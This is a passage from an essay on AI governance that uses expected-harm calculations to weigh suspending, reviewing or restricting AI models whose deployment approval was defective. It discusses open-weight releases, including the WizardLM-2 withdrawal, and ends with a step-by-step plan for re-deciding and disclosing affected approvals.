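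The review itself costs $2 million, so it also has to prevent at least that much expected harm. At the lower level of harm, a possibly wrong approval costs an expected $10 million a year, or about $190,000 a week. If the review would find the error and the fix is cheap, the review pays for itself as long as the model would have stayed in use for about 11 more weeks after it. If the review would find only half of such errors, that period rises to about 21 weeks. Most hosted models stay in use longer than that, so a review looks worthwhile even where suspension clearly isn't.

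The answer is quite sensitive to the 5%. At $10 billion a year, a developer that used the patent office's figure of 2% would expect about $15 million of harm in four weeks and keep the model running. This is a good reason to ask what kind of defect produced a percentage before borrowing it from another field. An expired term might justify 2%, while hidden test results might justify 50%.

If a wrongly approved model does $200 million of harm a year, no probability of error is high enough to justify suspension. Even if the approval were certainly wrong, the model would do only about $15 million of harm in four weeks, which is less than the $20 million cost of suspending it. That figure is for a *sudden* stop, and a developer certain of the error would have other options besides leaving the model running unchanged. It could add safeguards immediately, or warn customers and withdraw the model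 over two months, and either might cost far less.

The calculation also leaves out who bears the losses. The developer and its customers bear the cost of suspension, while patients and strangers may bear most of the harm. A developer that counts only its own losses will suspend too rarely, so the people who estimate the harm should not be responsible for sales. An expected loss of $10 billion a year could come from many small injuries or from a 1% yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster. These count equally in the calculation, although nobody could compensate the victims of the disaster, and a cautious committee would pay more to avoid it.

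A committee can also restrict use without suspending it entirely. Suppose the danger comes mainly from detailed questions about biology, and blocking them for four weeks would cost $3 million and prevent 80% of the harm. If the possible harm is $10 billion a year, the block prevents about $31 million of expected harm, for a net gain of $28 million. Full suspension prevents all $38 million but costs $20 million, for a net gain of $18 million. If the possible harm is $200 million a year, even the block costs more than it saves. A committee that considers only full use and full suspension can therefore make an expensive mistake in either direction.

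### How published weights change the sum

Suspending a hosted model prevents nearly all the harm it would otherwise cause during the review. Publishing the weights removes most of that benefit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers also cannot guarantee that people with copies will install a corrected version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face alone.

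People can copy a released model within hours, before its developer withdraws it. In April 2024, researchers at Microsoft published a model called WizardLM-2 and deleted it the same day because they had "accidentally missed" a required safety test. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reported that people had already downloaded the model and put copies elsewhere. According to a report by The Information, reposted on Slashdot, Microsoft's policy required its Deployment Safety Board to approve models before publication. WizardLM-2 was weak by current standards and may have done little damage, but the same thing could happen with a far more capable model.

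Suppose the open-weight model in the invented example has been public since March, and 95% of any harm would come from copies already in other people's hands. With harm at $10 billion a year, taking down the official download page for four weeks would prevent only about $1.9 million of the expected $38 million. It might still be sensible, because it would also cost less than taking down a hosted model, since existing users could keep using their copies. But most of the risk would remain, whatever the committee decided about the approval.

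The calculation changes if the developer discovers the defect before publishing the weights, because a mistake would then last as long as people used the copies, instead of until the end of a review. If that is three years, a 5% chance of $200 million of harm a year comes to an expected $30 million. A four-week delay and a review together cost $22 million, assuming that delay costs as much as suspending the hosted model. The developer should therefore wait if the review would catch about three in four errors, even though the same yearly harm came nowhere near justifying suspension of the hosted model. If a recount of the vote on an unpublished open-weight model is tied, that is a reason to delay publication and vote again.

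Reopening an approval can still be useful after the model has been published. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends shifting to "ecosystem-level responses" if a released model turns out to be unacceptably risky. Besides warning hospitals and holding back the next version, the developer could ask hosting sites to remove copies or help other companies defend against whatever the model makes easier. These measures are worthwhile when the harm they prevent outweighs the resources they require, but they don't restore the choice the committee had before release.

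### What to do, in order

The following order seems sensible for a developer or regulator that has just discovered a defect, because it puts quick steps that prevent immediate harm before slower ones.

1. Date the defect. Appointment papers and payment records are better evidence than anyone's memory. The invented developer has a clear period, from 1 January to 1 July. If staff had supplied false test results, the affected period would run until the last decision that used them, even if the people responsible had left long before.

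2. List every decision from that period, including refusals, conditions and decisions to take no action. The labor board did this after it lost its quorum case. The NLRB's *Two-Member Cases* is a public list of 595 decisions, each with a status such as "Closed" or "New Decision," so a company could look up where its own case stood.

3. Keep the safeguards. The chief executive of the invented developer should order staff that day to leave the older model's safeguards in place, and should put on hold any release that hasn't happened yet. Refusals should stand for the moment too, with a date by which a valid body will reconsider them.

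4. Rank the decisions by risk. The labor board at first sought to reopen only the 96 cases still in court, according to Employer Law Report's *NLRB Seeks Remand of All 96 Decisions* (2010). That may be reasonable for old workplace disputes, but a dangerous model is just as dangerous if nobody has sued. The invented developer should start with the open-weight model if it is still unpublished, because that is the last chance to prevent copies from spreading. Otherwise it should start with whichever model could do the most harm that a new decision could still prevent. The software update can probably wait.

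5. Re-decide. The developer must first fill the seat properly. Members should then write down their views before they meet, and at least one reviewer should be someone who didn't vote the first time. The committee should use current evidence when it decides whether use may continue. It should choose between full use, a partial restriction and suspension separately for each model, and make that choice at the start of the review, since the calculation is about harm during those weeks.

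6. Disclose what happened. Customers need a short notice as soon as the safeguards are secure, because a hospital may want to add checks of its own during the review. The full account can follow with the new decisions. It should describe the defect, list the decisions it affected and state plainly which are now in force. ACUS gives similar advice to agencies, after finding that courts fairly often returned decisions without making clear whether they had cancelled them. For an open-weight model the notice may be the most useful step of all, since the people running copies are the only ones who can still switch them off.
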